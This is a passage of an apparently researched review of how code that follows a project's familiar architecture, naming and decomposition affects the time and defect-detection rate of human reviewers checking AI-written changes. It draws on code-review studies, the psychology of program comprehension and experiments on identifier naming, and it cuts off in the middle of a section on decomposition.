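# Structural familiarity and the cost of human review of AI-written code

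## Review cost, error detection and structural familiarity

In code review, a programmer checks somebody else's proposed change to a program before it is added. Companies and volunteer-run open-source projects both do this routinely. Since AI assistants began to write code, the number of proposed changes has grown faster than the number of people reviewing them. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one software company where the number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold in a little over a year, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold.

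Structural familiarity is how closely a change follows the architecture, naming and division into parts that its particular reviewer already knows. AI assistants might reduce review time by writing code that is familiar in this sense. However, reviewers could also skim past mistakes in familiar code, so review time and accuracy need separate measures.

### From proposed change to merge

The author edits a private copy of the code and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed set of changes for review before anyone merges it into the project. The reviewer sees a description and a diff, which shows the old and new text with the added and removed lines marked. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, outlined the usual sequence in well-known review tools such as GitHub's. After the author prepares the change, a person or tool picks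 the reviewers, who read the code, comment on particular lines and discuss the comments with the author. They then accept the change, reject it or ask for rework, which starts another round.

Code review at Google is usually brief. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the logs of about nine million changes and found a median size of 24 lines and a median of one reviewer. For more than 80% of the changes, the change's author went through at most one round of resolving comments.

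Much of the difficulty of reviewing a diff comes from the parts of the program it leaves out. *CG-Diff* (2026), which proposes arranging changes by how functions call one another, cites earlier research in which reviewers understood the reason for a change fairly easily but had more trouble relating it to the rest of the code. In *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers work through 25 real reviews from their own queues. In a fifth of the sessions, the reviewer had to open other pull requests for context. The reviewers also imagined the solution they expected and an ideal one, and compared the actual code with both. Structural familiarity presumably matters most in this comparison, because a change close to the expected solution leaves fewer differences to reconcile.

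Finding defects is only one reason programmers review code. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of them, and improving the code, such as its readability or consistency, was the top reason for 39%. But of the 570 review comments Bacchelli and Bird classified, 29% concerned code improvement and 14% concerned defects, mostly small logical errors. At Google, an early employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company had introduced review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Reviewers also use reviews to learn what their colleagues are building. A comment such as "we do this differently here" therefore serves one of the purposes of review, even if the code works.

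### What a review costs

The effort that matters in code review is the minutes of attention a person spends deciding about a change. Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020) came close to measuring this in *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review*. They used Google's tool logs to add up the time reviewers spent actively viewing, commenting on or working on a change, including time spent looking things up in documentation. The logs did not capture in-person conversations. The median was 4 minutes per change, and the 90th percentile was 48 minutes.

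In Sadowski and colleagues' earlier Google data, the median time from sending out a change to finishing its review was just under four hours. The two figures come from different years, so their ratio is rough, but most of those hours were clearly spent waiting. Elapsed time depends on the reviewer's other work, time zones and how fast the author answers. Its definition also varies. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) measures time-to-merge from when the author publishes the review. According to *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022), GitHub's statistic of the same name starts at the first commit (saved change) on the branch, so it also includes some of the time spent writing the code.

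Even measurements of attention time depend on how a study counts pauses. Sadowski and colleagues treated a reviewer's actions on a change as one session if no more than ten minutes separated them, and found a median of 2.6 hours of reviewing a week. The median developer reviewed four changes a week, which suggests about 40 minutes each, ten times Egelman and colleagues' median. The figures need not conflict, because a few long reviews can raise a weekly total without changing the median time per change, and the ten-minute rule counts some pauses as reading. But "review time" in a study's abstract could refer to any of these measures.

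Comments and review rounds are easier to count, and most large studies of review records rely on them. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used total comments, blocking comments and time to merge as its main review outcomes, comparing changes of similar size, month and part of the organisation. Matching on size matters because larger changes draw more comments; at Google the average reached 12.5 per change at around 1,250 lines. Comment counts also reflect teaching, since developers in their first year at Google typically drew more than twice as many comments per change as others.

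A missing comment is even harder to interpret. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests were approved with no written comment. Such an approval looks the same whether the reviewer read the code for half an hour or approved it immediately. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses human comments per thousand changed lines as a proxy for human attention in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest. People may well have been reading less, but cleaner code would also lower the rate.

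### Whether the reviewer finds the error

Detection rate, the share of the defects in a change that the reviewer finds, must be measured separately from review cost, because a reviewer who approves everything in ten seconds has a very low review cost but finds nothing. Ordinary review records can't be used to calculate it, because nobody knows how many defects a real change contained, so researchers plant defects. In *First Come First Served* (2022), participants reviewed a change of five files with two planted bugs, one in the first file and one in the last, and the researchers swapped the two files for half of the participants. They recorded which bugs each person found and how long each file stayed on screen, which provided a measure of detection and at least a rough measure of attention for the same review.

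Experiments of this kind are rare. Davila and Nunes found 48 studies of review outcomes, of which 41 used data from open-source repositories and only about 4% were experiments.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants rested their eyes longer on labelled code, up to 60% longer where it was more complex, while the length of their eye movements, a sign of how thoroughly they scanned, stayed about the same. The files contained planted faults, but by design the study did not score whether participants caught them. It therefore shows that a label can make reviewers look at code for longer, but not whether the extra time helps them find faults.

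Accuracy has a second half, the false alarm: a reviewer reports a defect in code that is correct. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) kept the three quantities apart, recording the defects found out of those planted, the minutes spent and the number of false reports. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, gives the reason for wanting the last of these. A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. The paper borrows its remedy from signal detection theory, which combines the hit rate $H$ (the share of errors that the checker corrects) with the false-alarm rate $FA$ (the share of true statements that the checker wrongly changes):

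$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, $d'$ measures how well the reviewer tells faulty passages from sound ones, and $c$ measures the reviewer's reluctance to flag a passage. Suppose one reviewer flags 8 of 10 faulty passages and 1 of 10 sound ones. That gives $d' = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12$ and $c = 0.22$. Another flags 9 of the faulty passages and 5 of the sound ones, which gives $d' = 1.28$ and $c = -0.64$. The second reviewer finds more faulty passages mostly because they flag more passages of both kinds.

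The formula is a little awkward to apply to code review. A diff has no fixed list of correct passages to use as the denominator for $FA$, which is one reason to count false reports instead. With two planted bugs, one person's hit rate can only be 0, ½ or 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is infinite at both 0 and 1. The usual correction adds half a hit and divides by one more than the number of errors, so two out of two becomes 0.83. Because each person can get only three possible hit rates, detection results are much more informative about groups than about individuals.

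### What structural familiarity covers

Much of what a reviewer knows about a project is its conventions, the choices its developers regularly make among workable alternatives, whether or not they are written down. These conventions fall into three layers. Architecture covers which kinds of code live where and which parts may call which others. Naming covers the words used for functions, variables and data. Decomposition is how a given task is divided among functions, classes, files and layers. Formatting (indentation, spacing, line breaks) is best treated as a separate surface layer, because a tool can reformat a file without changing any of these three, so perfectly formatted code can still have an unfamiliar structure.

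Structural familiarity depends on both the code and the reader. The same function may be familiar to one member of a team and strange to another, who may come to find it familiar after a month on the project. Readability in the general sense is supposed to hold for any competent reader. (At Google, the word refers more narrowly to a certificate that a developer can judge whether code meets the company's style guides in a given language, which is closer to convention.) Simplicity also differs from familiarity, since a short, plain function can follow none of the project's usual patterns.

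*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a pull request's correctness from its reviewability, which is whether it gives reviewers enough context, evidence and accountable human engagement to spend their effort productively. An incomplete change can be easier to review than a correct one. Reviewability is broader than structural familiarity because it also covers the stated reasons for a change and who will maintain it after it is merged.

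Familiarity with a file is easily confused with familiarity with the structure of its code. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that files they did not know took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which respondents described as deeper. This is good evidence that knowing the files helps, but little evidence about whether a familiar style helps, because a reviewer may know a file well and receive a change in an unfamiliar style, or open a file for the first time and find that it follows familiar patterns. Studies of review records that report on "code familiarity" usually count a person's past contributions to the project, which also measures the reviewer's history rather than the code's structure.

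### One change, written two ways

Take an online shop whose code has three layers. Handlers receive web requests, services hold the business rules, and repositories are the only code that talks to the database. An assistant has to add a way to cancel an order. One version follows the project:

```python
# handlers/orders.py
def cancel_order(request):
    order = order_service.cancel(request.params["order_id"])
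    return order_response(order)

# services/order_service.py
def cancel(order_id):
    order = order_repository.get_or_404(order_id)
    require_status(order, "paid")
    order_repository.set_status(order, "cancelled")
    return order
```

The other does everything in the handler, under names of its own:

```python
# handlers/orders.py
def void_purchase(request):
    pid = request.params["order_id"]
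    row = db.fetch_one("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", pid)
    if row is None:
        raise HttpError(404)
    if row["status"] != "paid":
        raise HttpError(409)
    db.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = ?", pid)
    return {"id": row["id"], "status": "cancelled"}
```

Suppose the project's helper functions do exactly what the second version spells out, so the two versions behave identically. Neither checks that the person sending the request owns the order, a serious defect that lets any customer cancel anyone's order. Elsewhere in this project, every service function that alters an order takes the user as an argument and calls `require_owner(order, user)` right after loading the order.

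A reviewer who knows the project has almost nothing to look up in the layered version. They already know the helpers, so they only need to check whether this function does what the neighbouring functions do. Comparing it with one of them would show that it lacks one argument and one line. But nothing requires the reviewer to make that comparison, and one who recognises the pattern may mentally fill in the missing line without noticing its absence.

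With the direct-query version, the same reviewer has to check whether "voiding a purchase" means cancelling an order or some kind of refund, and whether `pid` identifies an order, a product or a payment. The reviewer also has to check whether `set_status` does anything that the direct query would skip, such as writing to a history table, and whether the returned dictionary matches what `order_response` produces. Each check takes time and turns up no problem. The reviewer will probably also ask the author to move the query into the repository, which adds another round of review. That request doesn't imply a defect, so an experiment should count it separately from false alarms; otherwise, reviews of unfamiliar code would seem error-prone by definition. On the other hand, `WHERE id = ?` is now visible, and someone reading it slowly might well ask whose order it is.

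For a contractor on the first day, the direct-query version could easily take less effort to review than the layered one. It is all in one place, while the layered version calls four helpers that the contractor has never seen and would have to open.

Structural familiarity may affect the cost of review and the detection rate differently. The reviewers whom Gonçalves and colleagues observed counted "established patterns in the code" among the things that are easy to review, which suggests that familiarity lowers the cost. But they also said they need not invest much effort in the easy parts of a change, so they might miss errors there. Unfamiliar code can also lead reviewers to miss errors, by using up their attention on the wrong things. A senior developer at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird of reviews in which someone had commented on formatting and missed security problems. A direct test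 would give both versions of the cancelling function to reviewers who know the project, record their active minutes and false alarms, and count how many report the missing ownership check.

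## How programmers read code through patterns they already know

A reviewer who knows the online shop's code can roughly predict what `cancel` contains before reading its body: load the order, check its status, change the status, return the order. Psychologists have studied this anticipation in programmers since the 1970s. Their experiments seldom involved code review, but they offer the best available explanation of why familiar code might take less effort to review.

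### From a guess to an understanding

Ruven Brooks published the usual account of this process in 1983. In his account, a reader first guesses what the program does from its name, its documentation or the problem it deals with. That guess leads to smaller guesses about what the code must contain, and the reader checks them by looking for beacons, which are visible cues that typically signal a particular operation. *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension* (Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a function named `bubbleSort`, which leads a programmer to expect code that swaps two elements of an array. Finding the swap confirms the guess, and the reader can move on without working out every statement.

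In *Expert Programming Knowledge*, Détienne describes an experiment in which experienced programmers read Pascal programs one instruction at a time. At each step, they said what they learned from the new instruction and what they expected elsewhere in the program. An integer variable named `I` led them to expect a loop, and the line `I:=1` led them to expect `I:=I+1` further down. A counter combined with a certain kind of `while` loop suggested a search through a list. The programmers inferred a larger pattern from small cues and used it to fill in details they had not yet seen.

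Without descriptive names, familiar structure or documentation, readers have to work from the bottom up, reading each statement in turn and gradually working out what the statements do together. Détienne observed experts debugging code that had none of these cues. They ran the code in their heads, tracking the variables' values until they could tell what it was for.

Experts sometimes run familiar code mentally too. In a later experiment by Détienne and Elliot Soloway, the experts did this to check conventional programs for unforeseen interactions between the parts. They typically did so with programs that compute an average, apparently because they had learnt that the counter in such a program can cause trouble. A familiar pattern can therefore also remind a reader where to be careful.

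Programmers do not always come to understand a program in the same order. In a 1987 study by Nancy Pennington, programmers read a short program and then answered questions about it. They were faster and more accurate on the order in which its statements ran than on what its parts were for. This suggests that readers may work out how a program runs before they understand its purpose. After modifying the program, however, the programmers understood its purpose better and seemingly its order of execution less well. Anneliese von Mayrhauser and Marie Vans likewise treated comprehension as a means to another task, so how people read code depends partly on why they are reading it.

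Eye-movement research partly supports this account. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, cite earlier research in which experts jumped around the code and looked more at a method's signature (its name, inputs and output type) than at its body. In their own study, 53 programmers read short Java programs that appeared all at once, character by character as in a chatbot, or outline first with the details following. When code appeared gradually, the programmers' eyes made fewer but longer stops. Participants said the outline-first version helped them see the overall structure. But Su and colleagues also cite studies in which gaze changed while speed or accuracy did not, so a change in gaze is weak evidence of better understanding.

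### Programs that break the expected plan

*Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1984) proposes that expert programmers have two kinds of knowledge. The first consists of plans, stereotyped pieces of program that they recognise as a unit, such as a running total in a loop. The second consists of rules of discourse, the conventions for putting plans together. For example, a variable's name should reflect its function, and programmers should use `if` for something that happens at most once and `while` for something that may need repeating. *Knowledge Restructuring and the Development of Expertise in Computer Programming* (Davies, 1992) reproduces a pair of programs that cap a convict's sentence at 99, one with `if` and the other with `while`. They behave identically because the loop can run only once, but `while` wrongly suggests that the step may repeat.

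A smaller experiment from the year before shows the effect of breaking a plan very clearly. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, gave 91 programmers, who had at least two semesters of programming behind them, one of two programs with a line missing. They did not say what the program was for. Both programs average the numbers that a user types in, stopping at 99999, which must not count towards the result. Translated from Pascal into Python, they look roughly like this:

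```python
# Alpha: follows the usual plan
total = 0
# missing line
while True:
    num = read_number()
    if num != 99999:
        total = total + num
        count = count + 1
    if num == 99999:
        break
print(total / count)
```

```python
# Beta: breaks it
total = -99999
# missing line
while True:
    num = read_number()
    total = total + num
    count = count + 1
    if num == 99999:
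        break
print(total / count)
```

The missing line in Alpha is `count = 0`. Beta includes 99999 in both the total and the count, and its odd starting values offset this, so its missing line is `count = -1`. Of the 47 people who saw Alpha, 37 completed it correctly, compared with 3 of the 44 who saw Beta. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two programs, but the paper's table and chi-square value of 47.7 both match these figures.) Beta has fewer lines and less nesting, so by standard measures of complexity it should have been easier.

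Correct answers took 2.26 minutes on average for Alpha and 3.98 for Beta, although only three people answered Beta correctly. The 41 people who got Beta wrong averaged 2.42 minutes, close to the time for a correct answer on Alpha, so their times alone would have shown very little of Beta's difficulty.

The 1984 study tested 94 novice students, 45 advanced students and 41 programmers from industry, according to *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015). The students filled in blanks in several pairs of programs, where one program in each pair followed the usual plans and the other broke them. According to Davies, the advanced students filled in 61% of the lines correctly and the novices 48%. The advanced students did better only on the programs that followed the plans.

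Détienne points out that when the advanced students made mistakes, they tended to fill in the line that fit the usual plan, even where the rest of the program made it wrong. If the strange code had simply confused them, their errors should have been more varied.

The professionals did a recall task instead. They saw each program three times, writing down as much as they could remember after the first showing and adding to or correcting their version after the other two. The two programs in a pair differed only in a couple of critical lines, which determined whether the program followed the plan. The professionals recalled more of these lines, and recalled them sooner, when the program followed the plan. This extends the finding to working programmers, but the task tested memory, so the evidence that experts lose their advantage comes from students.

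Later research supports the general idea of plans more than it confirms these particular numbers. Détienne noted in 1990 that most of the experiments had used Pascal. *An Exploratory Study of Writing and Revising Explicit Programming Strategies* (2020) cites evidence that plans depend partly on what a programming language makes easy, and other evidence that they shape people's programs across different language families. *Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* reports an experiment on object-oriented programming, a more modern style. After 35 minutes with a database program, experts understood the situation it dealt with better than novices did, but the two groups did not differ in their understanding of the program text. This is consistent with experts recognising larger patterns, though the experiment did not test the effect of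 breaking plans.

In a 1986 study by Robert Rist, experts asked which lines "did the same thing" divided programs almost entirely into plans, but they relied on plans less as the programs became more complex. A reviewer facing a large change may therefore get less help from plans than people did in experiments with programs of a dozen lines.

### Remembering code in chunks

How well experts remember code depends on how its lines are arranged. In 1976, Ben Shneiderman found that experienced programmers recalled more of a program than novices did when its lines were in normal order, but not when they were scrambled. General memory ability can't explain this, since it should have helped with both versions. The standard explanation is that experts remember several related lines as one unit, called a chunk, and scrambling breaks up these chunks.

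Katherine McKeithen and colleagues found the same pattern in 1981. In a later experiment by Woodrow Barfield, experts still did better than others when the chunks of code appeared in random order, as long as each chunk stayed intact. This hints that familiar building blocks could help reviewers even when the overall arrangement of a change is new, but Barfield did not test review.

McKeithen and colleagues also investigated what holds a chunk together. They had people memorise the reserved words of the language ALGOL W and recall them over 25 trials, then looked for words that were always recalled together. Some novices grouped words by spelling, or into English phrases such as "bits of string". Experts grouped them by their use in programs, for instance `while` with `do`. Beth Adelson found a similar difference with whole lines of code. She showed people 16 lines in random order, which could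 be grouped either into three complete programs or into five kinds of statement. Experts recalled the lines program by program, while novices recalled them by kind of statement.

Thinking at this higher level can make details easier to miss. In some conditions of a later experiment by Adelson, novices answered questions about programs more accurately than experts did. Adelson suggested that experts have learnt to concentrate on what a program does and pay less attention to the details of how it does it. This is an efficient way to understand most code, but reviewers also have to check those details.

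Chunks can replace parts of the actual code in memory. Détienne asked experts to recall Pascal programs after debugging them. Some remembered a counter as `I` when its name was `J`, and one remembered a `repeat` loop as the `while` loop that most of the others had expected. Another recalled a separate subprogram for creating files, which stock-management programs usually have but this one did not. These experts seem to have remembered what kind of code it was and filled in typical details.

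### Beacons and layout in a brain scanner

Siegmund and colleagues tried to observe directly how the two ways of reading differ, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain. The 11 participants, eight students and three professional programmers, first studied short Java functions with meaningful names. In the scanner, they saw versions of these functions and had up to 30 seconds to decide whether each one still did the same job. For comparison, they worked out the output of other functions whose names gave no clue to their purpose, which forced them to read from the bottom up.

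Brain activity was lower for the functions the participants had studied. Siegmund and colleagues interpret this as lower mental effort, and they write in their abstract that it confirms that beacons ease comprehension. However, the experiment also tested beacons separately. The studied functions came in four versions, with meaningful or scrambled names and normal or disrupted layout. Neither names nor layout made a significant difference to brain activity.

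The lower activity could therefore have come from the training, or from the difference between recognising a function and calculating its output. The paper acknowledges that, with only 11 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of names or layout. The experiment also found no separate sign of plans in brain areas related to memory. The paper offers three possible reasons: the participants were too inexperienced to have formed plans, plans use the same circuits as comprehension in general, or the theory is wrong.

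Later papers have tended to cite the more favourable comparison. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) cites the 2017 experiment as support for the idea that highly probable beacons help people read, which would link beacons to surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each piece of code is to a language model. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) also attributes the lower brain activity to beacons. It adds that a later study combining fMRI with eye tracking found that looking at a beacon led participants to recall its meaning. That is more direct evidence for beacons, but the 2017 experiment is probably better evidence about prior exposure. Its participants had just studied the functions, so it compared code they already knew with code they did not.

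### How reviewers understand a change

The study by Gonçalves and colleagues shows how these habits look in ordinary work. Most of the ten reviewers had been recommended for their skill, and most had been programming for more than a decade. They thought aloud over a video call while reviewing and answered questions after each review. The changes ranged from 2 lines to more than 34,000, although most of the largest change was a generated file.

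In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer began by building context, usually by reading the title and description, and often the related issue or earlier discussion. In the other two, the reviewer already knew enough to skip this step. Context helped reviewers form expectations about the code. One reviewer read that a change would count "lazy loads" (fetching data only when the program needs it) and correctly guessed that the author would count them per request and log the result.

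Reviewers mostly read changes of up to about 176 lines from top to bottom. For larger changes, they often sorted the code by difficulty, either reviewing the easy parts first or starting from the core of the change and following its effects. They also split changes into smaller pieces, such as individual commits or functional areas, and reviewed these one by one. This made the work manageable, but reviewers could lose the overview, and in two reviews the reviewer went back at the end and read the whole change in order.

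Reviewers felt that reviews went faster when the code matched their expectations. One said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it". Another said that agreeing on a solution with the author beforehand made the review much smoother, because they then only had to check that the code matched it. A third, who reviewed all changes to one project, went through a change without stopping to think. This reviewer attributed that to long experience with the code and said that a completely new kind of change could take an hour.

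Reviewers did not always try to understand the whole change. Some concentrated on the overall reasoning or their own area of expertise, some read only part of the change, and some settled for a superficial understanding. Size and complexity were common reasons. One reviewer said of a large change that it was "impossible to fit [it] into my head", and another said they trusted the automated tests for really big changes. Reviewers also left questions for a later round or relied on a colleague who knew that part of the code better, so a partial review can be a sensible division of labour.

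The study is limited evidence for the theories. Gonçalves and colleagues analysed their transcripts using an existing model of comprehension, in which readers combine what they know with the code in front of them to build a mental model. Their results show that this model can describe expert review, but they did not test it against a rival. They also did not vary the style of the code while keeping its content the same, so we can't infer from the reviewers' remarks about familiar code how much time familiarity saved.

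### From general plans to a project's conventions

Most of these experiments tested general programming knowledge, such as running totals and counters, which programmers learn in introductory courses and see in many projects. By contrast, the online shop's rule that a service function calls `require_owner` right after loading an order exists in only one codebase. A developer who has read thirty such functions might well recognise the sequence as a unit, much as Soloway and Ehrlich's participants recognised a running total. Gonçalves and colleagues say that reviewers have a mental model of the system, including its coding patterns, that lets them notice code that doesn't fit. But none of the experiments measured how much exposure a developer needs to learn a plan specific to one project, or how much harder a change is to review when it ignores that plan.

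The effect is also probably smaller for AI-written code. Beta is a very strange program that starts a counter at −1, which few assistants would do. The direct-query version of the cancelling function breaks the shop's conventions, but any experienced web developer would recognise its steps: fetch a row, check that it exists, check its status, update it. Such code still follows general plans, so it should be easier to understand than Beta, even if it looks out of place to the reviewer.

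Comprehension tasks also differ from searching for defects. Someone filling in a blank gets credit for supplying the line that should be there, but the reviewer in the shop example has to notice that it is missing. Détienne observed that experts debugging another person's program sometimes failed to check whether the code contained a value they strongly expected.

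## What naming, decomposition and placement each contribute

An AI assistant can write ordinary logic and still break a project's conventions by choosing different names, splitting the code up differently or putting it somewhere else. Researchers have studied how each of these affects readers, but they have studied names far more than the other two, and most of the studies used code the readers had never seen.

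### Full words, abbreviations and single letters

A good name saves the reader from working out what a value is for. The variable name `isPrimeNumber` shows the purpose of a whole function, whereas `pn` leaves the reader to infer it from the arithmetic.

In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues tested how much naming matters with 128 students and professionals. Participants read up to 12 short functions without comments, six of them textbook algorithms and six from production code. Each function had three versions that differed only in whether the names were full words, abbreviations or single letters. After reading a function for a minute or two, participants described its purpose from memory and then picked out the names they remembered from a list of six.

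On a scale from 0 to 5, the descriptions averaged 3.91 for full words, 3.72 for abbreviations and 3.10 for single letters. Single letters scored significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Participants recognised 81% of the full words and abbreviations, but 72% of the single letters.

The effect of names varied widely between functions and was significant for the descriptions of only three of the 12. Single-letter names did not appear to worsen descriptions of quicksort, a sorting algorithm that most programmers learn as students, presumably because participants recognised its structure. Names may therefore matter most when the rest of the code offers few familiar cues. Single-letter names also hindered participants more if they were less comfortable with the programming languages.

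In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt came closer to code review by timing 72 professional C# developers as they looked for defects. Each developer searched three 15-line functions for a logic error and three others for a syntax error, such as a missing semicolon. In each set, one function had whole words as identifiers, another had abbreviations and the third had single letters. Comments at the top explained what every variable meant.

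The developers found 0.78 logical defects a minute when the names were words, about 19% more than with abbreviations (0.65) or letters (0.66). The median search took 84 seconds with words and about 100 seconds with either alternative. Names had no significant effect on how fast developers found syntax errors, which they could spot without understanding the code. This suggests that words help people understand code rather than just see it more easily. Developers also scrolled back to the explanatory comments less often when the names were words.

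However, the experiment measured speed, not detection rate. The developers knew that every function contained a defect, and the analysis left out anyone who failed to find one within three attempts. A reviewer doesn't know whether there is anything to find and can stop looking at any time, so poor names might lead to missed defects as well as slower reviews.

Familiarity may explain why the two experiments found different results for abbreviations. Lawrie and colleagues mostly used conventional ones, such as `len` for `length` and `cnt` for `count`. Hofmeister and colleagues generated most of theirs automatically by keeping only the first three consonants, so `request` became `rqs` and `histogram` became `hst`. They attribute the different results to how much of the original word each kind of abbreviation keeps. But programmers are also more likely to already know `len` than `hst`. Hofmeister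 and colleagues suggest that developers might memorise the abbreviations in their own codebase and no longer be slowed down by them. Neither experiment gave participants time to do this, so the suggestion is untested. If it is right, a name that slows down a newcomer might not slow down a regular reviewer.

Other experiments found no effect. Wilson (2021), in *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names*, compares the 19% result with two other 2017 studies. Scanniello and colleagues found no difference between abbreviations and full names, and Beniamini and colleagues found no difference in comprehension for single-letter variables. Wilson concludes that the issue is probably too small to worry about. That seems reasonable for a loop counter, but less so for a business's main terms, because a reviewer who misunderstands one of them could misread the whole change.

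### camelCase, underscores and the effect of training

Comparing naming styles is a cleaner test of familiarity, because `employeeName` and `employee_name` contain the same words. If camelCase helps only people who learnt to program with it, its advantage comes from familiarity, but if it helps everyone, the style itself must be easier to read.

*The impact of identifier style on effort and comprehension* (Binkley, Davis and colleagues, 2012) reports a series of experiments with 150 people. The 135 at Loyola University Maryland were students, some of whom had never programmed, and the programmers among them had mostly learnt camelCase. The 15 at Kent State University were all programmers and had mostly learnt underscores. Bonita Sharif and Jonathan Maletic ran the eye-tracking experiment with the Kent group.

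| Task | People | camelCase | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a name out of four moving clouds | 135 (Loyola) | 89% correct, 3.5 s | 84% correct, 3.1 s |
| Pick a name out of four still clouds, with eye tracking | 15 (Kent) | 5.4 s | 4.5 s |
| Mark every line of code that contains a name | 135 (Loyola) | 0.56 lines missed, 15.9 s | 0.72 lines missed, 17.2 s |
| Read English prose with some phrases joined into names | 135 (Loyola) | 1.22 of 2 questions correct, 47.1 s | 1.22 of 2 questions correct, 44.4 s |
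| Explain what a Java method does | 19 programmers (Loyola) | 7.2 out of 10, 142 s | 7.5 out of 10, 149 s |

Participants recognised isolated names more slowly in camelCase, although they made fewer mistakes with it in the first task. When they searched real code, they were slightly more accurate, and possibly slightly faster, with camelCase. When they had to explain what the code did, which is the task closest to review, neither the quality of their explanations nor their thinking time differed significantly.

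Training explains some of the difference in speed. In the task with moving clouds, students with more training were faster on camelCase than those with less, but slower on underscores. The statistical model had four levels of training, from none to more than two years, and the time disadvantage of camelCase shrank by 0.21 seconds with each step up. Over all three steps, this comes to 0.63 seconds, more than the average disadvantage of 0.42 seconds. Practice in one style therefore seems to have made the other slower to read, as we would expect if familiarity matters. Binkley and colleagues do not consider the evidence conclusive, because the effect was only just significant and did not appear in the eye-tracking experiment.

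Familiarity explains the difference in accuracy less well. In the moving-clouds task, the advantage of camelCase did not depend significantly on training. In another task, the Kent group studied a C++ program that mixed the two styles and then tried to recognise names from it. The less experienced programmers did better on the camelCase names, even though most of the group had learnt underscores. This is only weak evidence against familiarity, because the task had just 15 people and four names to recognise.

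In the prose task, the odds of answering correctly fell by 34% with each step up in computer science training when the paragraph contained camelCase. Binkley and colleagues suggest that the trained students found camelCase more distracting in ordinary English. The reading habits people learn from code may therefore help them only when they read code.

Earlier research on reading found that people recognise words more slowly without spaces between them, but not when a shaded box fills each space, much as an underscore does. Names with underscores therefore seem easier to split into words at first, though practice with camelCase probably reduces the difference.

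For a reviewer, this amounts to fractions of a second per name, and an automatic checker can enforce either style. Mixing the two styles might do more harm. On average, the Kent programmers recognised only two of the four names from the mixed program. Binkley and colleagues suspect that similar names in different styles, such as `c_sum` and `colSum`, confused the programmers, but the experiment had no single-style version for comparison.

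### One channel for the machine and one for people

Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*, suggest why names matter to readers even though they don't change how a program runs. They describe code as having an algorithmic channel, which specifies what the computer does, and a natural-language channel of names and comments, which the computer ignores. Programmers read both, and use the names and comments to avoid running the algorithm in their heads.

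Suppose a developer has a meaning $m$ in mind and writes code $\ell$ to express it. A computer recovers exactly one meaning from $\ell$. A human reader usually guesses from cues in both channels, so several meanings $m'$ are possible, each with some probability:

$$p(m' \mid \ell_{AL}, \ell_{NL})$$

Here $\ell_{AL}$ is the algorithmic part of the code and $\ell_{NL}$ is the natural-language part. Two versions can run identically and still differ in how likely a reader is to guess the intended meaning. If $\hat{\ell}$ uses familiar forms and names and $\tilde{\ell}$ uses odd ones, the theory predicts that

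$$p(m \mid \hat{\ell}) > p(m \mid \tilde{\ell}).$$

According to Casalnuovo and colleagues, programmers judge from their own experience which forms and names suit a task. The probability should therefore vary from reader to reader, as structural familiarity does. The name `void_purchase` would lower it for someone whose project calls the same operation cancelling an order, but perhaps not for someone from a company that calls it voiding a purchase.

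A mismatch between the two channels can also expose a defect. Hofmeister and colleagues give the example of a login function that mistakenly compares the password with the stored username. The comparison `password == user` looks wrong even without the rest of the function, but with single-letter names it becomes `p == u1`, and the reader has to look up both variables to see the problem.

Names help reviewers only if they are accurate. If a function's name suggests a check that its body never makes, a reviewer who relies on the name may not look for the check. Casalnuovo and colleagues argue that disagreement between what names suggest and what code does is a strong sign of confusing or defective code, and propose tools to search for it. Their paper presents a theory without testing it on readers, but it does explain why a reviewer could understand conventional code faster without checking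 it any more carefully.

### Decomposition and scattered information

A reviewer who already knows the helper functions has less code to read, but a newcomer, like the contractor in the order-cancelling example, has to open them or trust their names.

Splitting code up can also separate lines that only make sense together. Take a shop that computes each product's price once and then stores it:

```python
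# pricing.py
def price_for(product_id):
    if product_id not in stored_prices:
        stored_prices[product_id] = compute_price(product_id)
    return stored_prices[product_id]

# discounts.py
def apply_discount(product_id, percent):
    discount_repository.save(product_id, percent)
```

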